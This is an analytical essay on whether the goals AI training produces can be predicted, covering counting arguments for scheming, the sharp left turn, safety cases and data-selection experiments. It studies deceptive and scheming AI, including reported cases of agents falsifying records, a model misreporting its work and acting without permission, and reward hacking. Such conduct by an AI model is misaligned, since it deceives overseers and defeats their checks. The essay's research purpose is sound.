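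The set $A$ is also larger than people sometimes assume. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, even if it did not share human values exactly.

One reason Soares gives for a low probability is that alignment has no simple core for gradient descent to find, whereas general intelligence does. He describes this in terms of an attractor, a state that many different starting points lead to. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, so systems converge on them. What the system uses that thinking for is a "free parameter", and nothing pulls it equally strongly towards the developers' objective. But this doesn't show that anything pulls the system away from that objective. Pretraining, rewards and inductive bias still set the parameter, and we can't predict its value from the attractor argument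 alone.

Yudkowsky also relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give a system reasons to do the same things. An AI whose goal is paperclips and an AI whose goal is bright colours would both achieve more if they had more resources and nobody could switch them off. We could then predict the harm without predicting the goal, just as we can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting the moves.

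This removes the contradiction only for systems with goals that make power useful. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has a use for the whole planet, but a coding agent with a collection of habits for passing tests may have no use for power. Predicting harm therefore requires predicting what kind of goals a system will learn, including whether they are open-ended and concern the distant future. Developers may push systems towards such goals by training them on long and difficult projects.

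### Counting schemers

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives two versions of an argument meant to supply the missing probabilities. According to the strict counting argument, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, whereas a schemer can do so with almost any long-term goal. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore earn high reward, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. The hazy version is that there seem to be "lots of ways" to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think training would avoid it. Carlsmith finds the hazy version more convincing but admits that it is "not especially principled".

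Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn arithmetic. In their example, a network trains on 992 problems that each involve adding two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that get all the training problems right is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}.$$

Nearly all of these functions are useless outside training, since a function chosen at random would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each new problem right. If training were equally likely to pick any of them, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems. But real networks learn to add, and wider networks, which can represent more of the bad functions, usually generalise better.

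The network can also learn the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded a classifier for doing badly on data outside its training set. This produced networks with nearly perfect training accuracy but less than 53% accuracy on a test where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but produced one with 98.5% test accuracy.

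They argue that counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we know no reason to favour one. In a memo prompted by a draft of their essay, Turner argued against counting arguments for deceptive alignment and worried that unsound arguments were influencing policy proposals in Washington.

Hubinger and others replied that the arithmetic example counts functions when it should count parameter settings. Training adjusts a network's parameters, and many settings can produce the same function. Consider a toy network with 20 binary parameters. A simple rule that fits the data fixes five of them and leaves the other 15 free, so 32,768 settings produce that rule. Memorising the data fixes 12 parameters, and the other eight determine the answers to new problems, so there are 256 memorising functions, each produced by one setting. Counting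 settings therefore favours the simple rule by 128 to 1, which agrees with what real networks do, even though the memorising functions outnumber it by 256 to 1.

This lets the counting argument work in principle, but it changes what we have to count. Byrnes treats counting and simplicity as the same argument, because a solution that takes less information to specify leaves more of the network free to vary. To draw a conclusion about schemers, we would need to know how much of a real network each kind of goal takes up, and nobody has measured this. Carlsmith notes that people sometimes combine the strict argument with arguments from simplicity, and he finds discussions of simplicity "often problematically vague". A penalty on computation could favour honesty, since a schemer has to keep track of both the truth and its story, although Byrnes thinks this evidence might be very weak.

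Even without these points, the arithmetic example need not refute the hazy argument. Suppose a stranger borrows a book from a library with 1,000 novels and ten atlases. It is sensible to guess that the book is a novel. If we then learn that the stranger also chose the only jazz record on a shelf with 500 classical ones, that guess is still sensible, because a taste in music tells us little about a taste in books. Similarly, the fact that training avoids memorisation is evidence against schemers only if the same bias would also make training avoid scheming. A bias towards simple functions might do this, or it might favour schemers because their goals can be simple.

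Belrose and Pope believe that the evidence about inductive bias points against scheming, and they put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". This is far more confident than their main argument allows. They argue that we cannot infer a high probability of scheming from the number of possible schemers, but that would only leave us uncertain. They also argue that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically on noticing a subtle cue. But training can teach a model to change its behaviour in this way, as it did with the language models that claimed to be Hitler only when a prompt used a particular format.

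They also question whether a network has goals that can be counted. In their view, behaviour comes first, and a goal is a convenient description of it. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes operations and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Searching through more proposals would turn up plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre constantly and never operating. It wouldn't make the system blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery.

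This is a useful warning against assuming that a network has a separate slot into which any goal would fit. Their conclusion that an AI's goals are easy to predict from the behaviour in its training data is less convincing. They acknowledge that it is an open question which patterns in the data will dominate in situations unlike training, and those are the situations where a proxy goal matters.

### What "random" means for a goal

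*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to explain the difficulty. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners touching the edge. If we draw a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

| How to choose the chord | Probability that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Pick two random points on the circle and join them | 1/3 |
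| Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint | 1/4 |

Each method treats a different thing as evenly distributed, so each gives a different answer. The phrase "a random goal" is ambiguous in the same way until somebody specifies the process that produces the goal. The post's author is sceptical of anyone who confidently predicts the motives of future AI, whether the prediction is optimistic or pessimistic.

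A commenter objected that the ambiguity hardly matters, because friendly goals would be rare under almost any method of choosing goals unless someone built in a lot of specific information. The author replied that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs easily because they were useful. We do not know how hard it is to design training that favours "don't kill us" as strongly as evolution favoured legs.

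The two views were closer than this suggests. The author agreed that counting provides some evidence. The commenter made up figures to illustrate their view, in which a random superintelligent network had almost no chance of being friendly, starting from a pretrained model raised the chance to about 20%, and further training raised it to perhaps 50%. Nearly all of that increase comes from the details of training.

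### New options

Even if developers knew what goals a system had learned, it might behave very differently once it became more capable. Soares illustrates this with an imaginary company, OpenMind, which trains AI systems in games and simulations to follow instructions in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to avoid stripping a landscape of its resources. The systems also learn to answer moral questions well, and the company decides that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes capable enough to master fields far outside its training, such as bioengineering. Its habits of accurate thinking carry over to these fields, but its willingness to be shut down does not, because it can now recognize that being shut down would stop it from achieving its goals.

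Soares calls this moment the "sharp left turn". In a later post, he says it is likely to break many of a system's existing alignment properties. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky adds that many problems may appear at about the same time if capabilities grow quickly.

An increase in the number of options is not enough to cause this. Suppose each option has a value $V$ by the intended standard and a value $P=V+e$ by the proxy, where $V$ and the error $e$ are independent and follow the same standard normal distribution. A system that picks the option with the highest $P$ gets, on average,

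$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid P]=\frac{P}{2}.$$

If the system picks the option with the highest proxy score, its choice has an average intended value of about 1.1 when there are ten options and about 2.3 when there are 1,000, so more choice improves the outcome by the intended standard. But if we add one option that lets the system tamper with the measurement, with intended value $V=-10$ and proxy error $e=100$, the system will choose it. The danger comes from new kinds of option, where the link between the proxy and the intended goal no longer holds.

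A forecaster can anticipate some of these problems. For example, nobody had to see an AI tamper with its own scoring to realise that a system that wanted a high score might do so. Yudkowsky agrees that developers could deliberately bring about future problems early and study them, but he says this would work only if they foresaw all the dangerous ones, reproduced them in weaker systems, and found solutions that still worked on stronger ones. He expects training against a toy version of a takeover to produce only narrow fixes, which a superintelligence would break.

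He also roughly estimates that around half of the problems he expects from superintelligence will first appear after AIs begin deceiving their developers. Deception is itself one of these problems, and he assumes, knowing nothing else, that it is about average in how early it appears. Belrose and Pope criticise this kind of reasoning from ignorance, so the estimate deserves little weight. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did try to falsify their records, so researchers have at least been able to observe one form of deception in systems that OpenAI could still shut down.

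The boldest reply to Soares is that alignment generalises further than capabilities do. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, sets out this case alongside his and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about autonomy and supervision. People can correct an AI as it meets new situations if they continue to supervise it closely, but not if it learns and acts on its own for long periods. The review reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion.

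There is also reason to be careful with evidence from current models. A person who notices that a belief makes no sense can permanently discard it, and scientists can leave discredited ideas out of the next textbook. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* argues that language models do not accumulate corrections in this way, except within a limited context or during training that is partly anchored to human knowledge. If the sharp left turn requires such accumulation, the good behaviour of today's models is weak evidence that alignment would survive it, and their bad behaviour may also be weak evidence that it would not.

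### Goals that change

A correct forecast of a system's goals could become obsolete if the system reflects on them, even if it gains no new options. It might notice that two of its motives conflict, decide that one was an accident of training, and discard it. Yudkowsky writes that a choice of goals has "multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints", meaning that several sets of goals could each be stable under further thought. Predicting which set a system reaches would require knowing both its original motives and how it reasons about them.

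The best reply is that an agent usually has a reason to protect what it values. Soares himself gives the example that clever people want more accurate beliefs but don't want to rewire their brains to enjoy food only as far as it helps them reproduce. They keep their proxies even after they understand what natural selection favoured. If AI systems do the same, a forecast of their goals at the end of training could stay accurate for a long time, although this would be bad news if those goals were proxies.

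This stability is most plausible in a system with one dominant goal. Suppose a coding agent wants to please users, pass tests and finish quickly, all about equally strongly. When these motives conflict, it can't resolve the conflict just by trying to protect what it values. A small change in how it first thinks about the conflict could determine which motive it puts first. It might also find a compromise, as Turner imagined for his diamond-making AI. Reflection therefore makes predictions less reliable for systems with many competing motives, the kind shard theory expects.

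Continued training could also change a system's goals. *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* considers an AI that already behaves well in training only to protect its goal. If the network could contain a more effective agent, gradient descent will move towards that agent, keeping some of the old agent's components and replacing others. The old goal may not survive, because it came from all those components working together. The training score doesn't favour the old goal either, because a capable schemer can score well with any goal.

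That argument shows why the old goal might be lost, but not that the new one would be random. Gradient descent makes small changes to an existing network, so a goal that doesn't affect the score could remain largely intact. It could also drift in a consistent direction if some goals fit more easily with the improved components. Which of these happens depends on how path-dependent training is. The evidence on this from small networks is mixed, and those networks weren't agents that understood their training.

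### One critical attempt

The last premise makes the others urgent. Yudkowsky writes that if people could retry after every catastrophe, they would eventually find out which ideas work. People can learn from weaker systems, but not from an error that kills everyone. Forecasts tested on weaker systems therefore have to be right about a more powerful one before anyone can check them on it, although this doesn't make goals any harder to predict.

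Soares describes a common reply. Before a small group could build an AI that overpowers everyone, a larger actor, such as a government, would have a slightly weaker one and could use it to stop any single system from getting out of control. Serious errors would then happen while people could still recover from them. Soares answers that human abilities were a sharp break from those of other animals, and he expects a similar break with AI. This disagreement is about how quickly capabilities will grow and who will have them, so evidence about proxy goals could not settle it.

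### Whether evidence could count against the argument

The review *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises the 2025 book for not stating its premises clearly or presenting a theory that data could disprove. According to the review, the book's central thesis is that training like today's will produce alien minds with preferences very different from ours, and the book supports this thesis with an analogy to evolution rather than evidence about AI.

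The criticism fits the barn example well. Someone who predicts "Who knows!" will never be surprised by the proxy an AI learns. Even an AI that cared about red barns would be compatible with that prediction, if this were presented as one lucky case. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky makes more definite claims, including that capabilities will generalise further than alignment, which researchers can look for in existing systems. Langosco and colleagues found a small example in agents that kept the skill of crossing a level but not the goal of reaching the coin. The repair with a few randomly placed coins is evidence against Yudkowsky's view.

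*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to a critique of the book, is more lenient about the demand for a well-supported theory. Its author thinks AI safety lacks an established framework, and so expects people to make very different arguments for the same danger. The author doesn't take this disagreement as strong evidence against the danger, but does take it as a reason to be wary of assigning a high probability to doom.

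In 2022, Soares anticipated the charge that his view was unfalsifiable. He said that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, because he expected AI systems to give them before the sharp left turn. He could change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his model, or if AI systems passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn. He could not specify those levels but hoped to recognise them when he saw them. He also conceded that people who doubted his model would probably go on doubting it until it was too late, because they had already seen most of the early evidence he expected.

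## What follows for the priorities of alignment research

Researchers who agree about how predictable proxy goals are can still disagree about how much effort should go into predicting them. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues named two main questions about learned optimisers: when training will produce one, and what its objective will be. Shard theory's developers went further and built a research programme around the relation between training variables and learned values. The programme appealed partly because researchers could practise on existing systems, where even a rough ability to predict a system's goals would be useful.

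### Why prediction might come first

Many plans for building a safe AI system already depend on a prediction of this kind. In 2021, Hubinger proposed that developers state it in what he called a training story. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) divides a training story into a training goal and a training rationale. The training goal describes what the developers want the model to be doing internally. The training rationale is their account of how and why training will produce such a model.

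In the paper's own training story, the goal is a model that only predicts what it would observe. People could use it by asking, for instance, what human alignment researchers would write. The main worry is that training will instead produce a deceptive agent that pretends to be such a predictor. The rationale is that pretraining on text is fairly unlikely to produce deceptive agents, and that tools for inspecting the model may deal with the remaining risk. The first claim is a forecast of the model's goals from its training parameters. If it is wrong, the inspection tools have to deal with more risk.

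Developers are starting to write similar arguments for real systems. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case that relies only on containing the system need not mention its goals, but one that relies on the system's goals to make it behave well needs either a training rationale or evidence from the finished model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes, along with a requirement for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour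 throughout training.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general case for putting prediction first. Most alignment techniques, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples, work by changing the data a model learns from. The data shape the algorithms inside the model, and those algorithms determine what it does in new situations. Developers are therefore programming the model indirectly, and if they don't understand these two steps, they don't know what program they will get.

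In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) concludes that alignment is about choosing the right data. He argues that data matter more than architecture because training one architecture on different datasets gives completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn very similar representations. But the data don't fully determine what a model learns. McCoy and colleagues trained copies of BERT on the same examples, and the copies still differed widely in whether they used a shortcut.

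### Choosing data to select a rule

The mathematics behind this programme is singular learning theory, which deals with models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. Suppose $v$ is the intended solution and $u$ is a cruder proxy. For a learner that follows Bayes' rule, the odds of ending up near $u$ instead of $v$ after $n$ training examples are roughly given by

$$\log\frac{P(u)}{P(v)}\approx n(\ell_v-\ell_u)+(\lambda_v-\lambda_u)\log n,$$

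where $\ell$ is a solution's average loss and $\lambda$, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity. If we halve the amount of extra loss we will tolerate around a solution, the volume of acceptable parameter settings shrinks by a factor of about $2^{\lambda}$. A simple solution has a small $\lambda$ because its parameters need not be set very exactly.

Suppose the intended solution's loss is 0.01 lower than the proxy's and its $\lambda$ is 50 higher. The learner then favours the proxy until $n/\log n$ reaches 5,000, at about 54,500 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues take this as a warning that training data can specify the intended behaviour perfectly and still lead a learner with limited data to a simplified version of it.

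If no training example separates the two solutions, their losses are equal and only complexity matters. A difference of 1 in $\lambda$ would then favour the simpler solution by a factor of about 10,000 after 10,000 examples. This suggests that adding data that make the unwanted solution more complex relative to the wanted one could influence which is learned, even if no example distinguishes them.

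Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried this on small transformers that had to judge whether sequences of parentheses were correctly nested. In the training data, every sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses was also correctly nested. A model could therefore learn the nesting rule or simply count. To choose new data, Wang and Murfet used a linear approximation,

$$d\mu=\chi\,dh,\qquad dh=\chi^{\dagger}d\mu,$$

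where $d\mu$ is a change in the model's internal structure, $dh$ is a change in how much weight each kind of training example receives, and $\chi$ is a table of measured sensitivities. The second equation inverts the first as nearly as possible ($\chi^{\dagger}$ is called the pseudoinverse), so it gives the change in data that should produce a desired change in structure.

The researchers made two new datasets by adding sequences to the original data, then trained 100 models on each of the three datasets. They tested the models on sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but incorrect nesting. Models trained on the original data averaged 31.0% accuracy. Adding sequences that were correct except for two surplus closing parentheses at the end lowered the average to 0.4%, and all 100 models relied on counting parentheses. Adding sequences with almost equal numbers of opening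 and closing parentheses instead raised the average to 49.7%.

Both rules give the same answers on all the added sequences, so this is some of the best evidence that a developer could influence which proxy a system learns even where training cannot penalise that proxy. But the experiment was much better at eliminating the nesting rule than at promoting it. Wang and Murfet also meant the third dataset to make counting more complex, but it worked by making nesting simpler instead. They suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a linear approximation. Since they got the direction of the effect right for the wrong reason, researchers should be cautious about applying the method elsewhere.

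The method also needs examples of what it is meant to predict. Wang and Murfet measured the sensitivities in 30 models, some of which had already learned each rule. The developer of a frontier model doesn't have a set of fully trained versions of it with different goals to measure.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues respond to the objection that trial and error has worked well enough so far. They point out that steam engines also began with tinkering, but safety required a theory of heat once engineers pushed the engines to higher pressures. In Hoogland's more detailed account, a steamboat boiler exploded at Norwich in 1817 and killed ten people, and a parliamentary committee then recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. Theory mattered in the long run, but these first remedies came decades before thermodynamics.

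### If training could remove every proxy

A developer who could remove every proxy goal during training would have little need to predict them. Minimax regret training, which searches for the situations where an agent does worst, came close to this in small mazes without a list of proxies. It depends on the search finding situations where the proxy and the intended goal call for different behavior, and on the reward being correct in those situations.

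Even this takes some foresight, because someone has to decide what the search may vary. In a maze, it can vary nearly everything. For a coding agent, the developer has to choose whether to vary the tests, the wording of the request or the agent's chance of getting caught. A forecast of the kinds of proxy goal the agent is likely to learn could guide that choice.

OpenAI's September guidelines take a similar approach, according to The Indian Express. They recommend cleaning up training datasets and adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment, so that training doesn't reinforce reward hacks. This depends on the graders detecting the hacks. It may also leave the reasoning behind the hacks intact, as in Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner's experiment, where a model became more likely to hack after training only on honest solutions.

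The approach fails completely against a scheming system, which behaves well in training in order to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith estimates a 25% probability that ordinary machine learning methods would produce scheming if developers used them to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme.

It would be more useful to predict whether training will produce a schemer at all than to predict the schemer's exact goal. Knowing the exact goal would not help much, since so many goals could lead to the same behaviour.

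### If developers could read the goal afterwards

If developers test a finished model, they don't have to predict what training will do to it. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is an example. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

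The tests could catch this without anyone having predicted it. However, OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. To do better next time, it needs some idea of which parts of the training made the model more deceptive, and whether a new run will avoid the problem. Without this, developers can only keep training models and discarding the bad ones, which is expensive and gives deceptive models repeated chances to pass the tests.

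This alternative assumes that the tests include situations where the likely goals lead to different behaviour, and that the model doesn't behave differently because it recognises a test. Examining the model's internals could relax the second assumption, if researchers learn to do it reliably. Hoogland sees interpretability and the choice of data as complementary, with interpretability used to tell apart two models that behave alike in training, and the choice of data used to get the right one.

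A forecast also affects how much a passed test is worth. Suppose a test passes every acceptable model and wrongly passes a fraction $m$ of the bad ones. If a training recipe (a complete choice of data, rewards and methods) produces a bad model with probability $p$, then the probability that a model is bad despite passing is

$$\frac{pm}{pm+1-p}.$$

If the test misses a tenth of bad models, a model that passes has a 1.1% chance of being bad under a recipe with a 10% risk, and a 4.1% chance under one with a 30% risk. To reduce that chance to 0.1%, the test could miss about 0.9% of bad models under the safer recipe, but only about 0.2% under the riskier one. Knowing which recipe is safer, and using it, therefore allows the test a miss rate about four times higher.

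### If goals change after training

Reflection, contact with other AI systems or further learning could make a forecast out of date. Someone who expects this might prefer to study how goals change, or how to keep correcting a system in use. Whether the original forecast still matters depends on how much of the starting goal survives. If $T$ is the training parameters, $g$ a goal at the end of training and $h$ a later goal, then

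$$P(h\mid T)=\sum_g P(h\mid g)\,P(g\mid T),$$

assuming that training affects the later goal only through the goal it first produced. If every starting goal leads to the same spread of later goals, then $P(h\mid g)$ does not depend on $g$ and predicting the starting goal is pointless.

In less extreme cases, the forecast loses part of its value. Take the two recipes with risks of 30% and 10% again. Suppose that 80% of systems with an acceptable goal keep one, and that 10% of those with a bad goal later acquire an acceptable one. The risks become 41% and 27%. Both recipes are more dangerous than forecast, and the gap between them has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 14, but the same recipe is still safer.

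So this reason for putting prediction second is decisive only if changes after training nearly erase its effect. Developers would still have to predict where those changes lead, and there is much less evidence on that than on what training produces.

### How accurate a prediction must be

The accuracy a developer needs depends on the decision. Suppose a safer recipe has an extra cost $c$, and a bad outcome would do harm $H$ in the same units. The safer recipe is worth choosing if

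$$p_{\text{risky}}-p_{\text{safe}}>\frac{c}{H}.$$

If the estimated risks are 30% and 10% and the two recipes cost the same, each estimate could be wrong by up to 10 percentage points without changing the choice. If the safer recipe's extra cost is 5% of the cost of the harm, the estimated gap of 20 points could be too large by almost 15 points without changing the choice.

Such a comparison needs few training runs. If the true risks are 30% and 10%, a researcher who trained 30 models with each recipe would find more bad models under the riskier recipe about 97% of the time. Several of the maze and classifier experiments were far larger.

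A choice between recipes does not make the better one acceptable, though. If the bad outcome is a catastrophe, a 10% risk is far too high, and the developer needs to know that the risk lies below some strict limit. Suppose the limit is 0.1%. If the true failure rate were exactly 0.1%, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs would be $0.999^n$. For 95% confidence that the rate is lower, this has to be at most 0.05, so

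$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}995.$$

A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4,700 runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents took 40 minutes per run, so 3,000 runs would take about 12 weeks on one machine. For a frontier model, even a second full run is a major expense, and 3,000 would be unaffordable.

A developer can't get round this by giving one model 3,000 tests. Those tests could show that the model rarely fails in situations like the ones tested, but they all use the same weights, so they give almost no evidence about what a different seed would have produced. That may not matter to a developer who releases only one model, because they only need to know about that model. When the required level of safety is very high, this is the best argument for putting more effort into testing finished models than into forecasting.

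### Whether small models can replace the missing runs

If small models learned the same goals as large ones, developers could do their 3,000 runs on small models, using much less compute. The most direct evidence on whether results transfer from small models to large ones concerns prediction errors, not goals. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets and measured their losses on six test sets. They wanted to know whether a change of dataset that helped or hurt a small model would do the same to a model with 760 million parameters.

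Models with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less computation, had losses that correlated highly with those of the large models. This held even on some tasks where the small models answered no better than chance. That is encouraging because it means a model may react to its training data in an informative way before it is competent. But the smallest models, with 40 million parameters and 370 times less computation, were poor predictors on two of the six test sets.

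The correlation was also less useful for some decisions than for others. When Khaddaj and colleagues used smaller models to choose training data for the large one, the chosen data beat a random selection at every size they tried, but the benefit began to shrink once the small models used four times less computation. In separate experiments with image classifiers, the predicted and actual losses on individual images from ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, had a correlation of at most about 0.21. The researchers attributed this partly to imperfect methods and partly to the randomness of training.

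Findings about goals may be harder to transfer from small models to large ones than findings about losses. A small model may not be able to form the concept of a grader, in which case it can't learn to please one. Results have also differed between models much closer in ability, as they did for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 after the same training on insecure code. And 760 million parameters is tiny by current standards, so applying even the result about losses to a frontier model requires a large extrapolation.

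For comparing recipes, imperfect transfer may be good enough, since small models only have to put the recipes in the right order. For showing that a risk is below 0.1%, the doubt about transfer soon outweighs everything else. Suppose 3,000 small runs establish a failure rate of 0.1%, and there is a 95% chance that the large model has the same rate. If it doesn't, suppose the rate is 10%. The overall risk is

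$$0.95\times0.001+0.05\times0.1\approx0.006,$$

or 0.6%, and most of it comes from the chance that the small models were misleading. More small runs would not reduce that part. Only comparisons with large models could, and there are few of those. If small models had correctly predicted the behaviour of 20 large ones in a row, we could be 95% confident only that the method fails less than about 14% of the time, even assuming that the next model resembled the previous 20.

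Researchers could test the less demanding kind of transfer now. They could rank several reinforcement learning recipes by how often small models trained with them learn a particular proxy, then train a few larger models with each recipe to see whether the order holds. If it held for proxies such as passing the tests instead of doing what the user wants, developers could use small experiments to help choose recipes.

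### When each ranking would be right

Prediction should come first if developers have to choose a training recipe before they have any other good way to influence or detect the resulting goal. This would happen if capable systems understood their training early enough to behave well for the wrong reasons, and if nobody could reliably tell their goals from their internals. For prediction to take priority, differences between recipes must also carry over from systems that researchers can train many times to those they can train only once, and the goals must last long enough for the choice of recipe to matter.

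Predicting proxy goals should be a lower priority if developers can produce correctly rewarded situations in which the intended goal and its rivals lead to different behavior, or if they can inspect finished models and catch nearly all the bad ones. Coarse forecasts would still help developers choose the situations and design the inspections, but more precise forecasts would add little. Prediction should also be a lower priority if later changes to a model erase most of the effects of training, or if experiments on small models don't rank training recipes in the order that holds for large ones. In that last case, prediction would be as important as its advocates believe, but research on it would not yet help anyone choose how to train a large model.

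The right ranking of priorities can also differ between decisions made by the same developer. When a developer is choosing between training recipes, it has no model to examine yet, so a rough forecast may be the best guide available. Once it has trained a model and is deciding whether to release it, it needs the risk to be very low, and examining that model is a better use of effort than forecasting.
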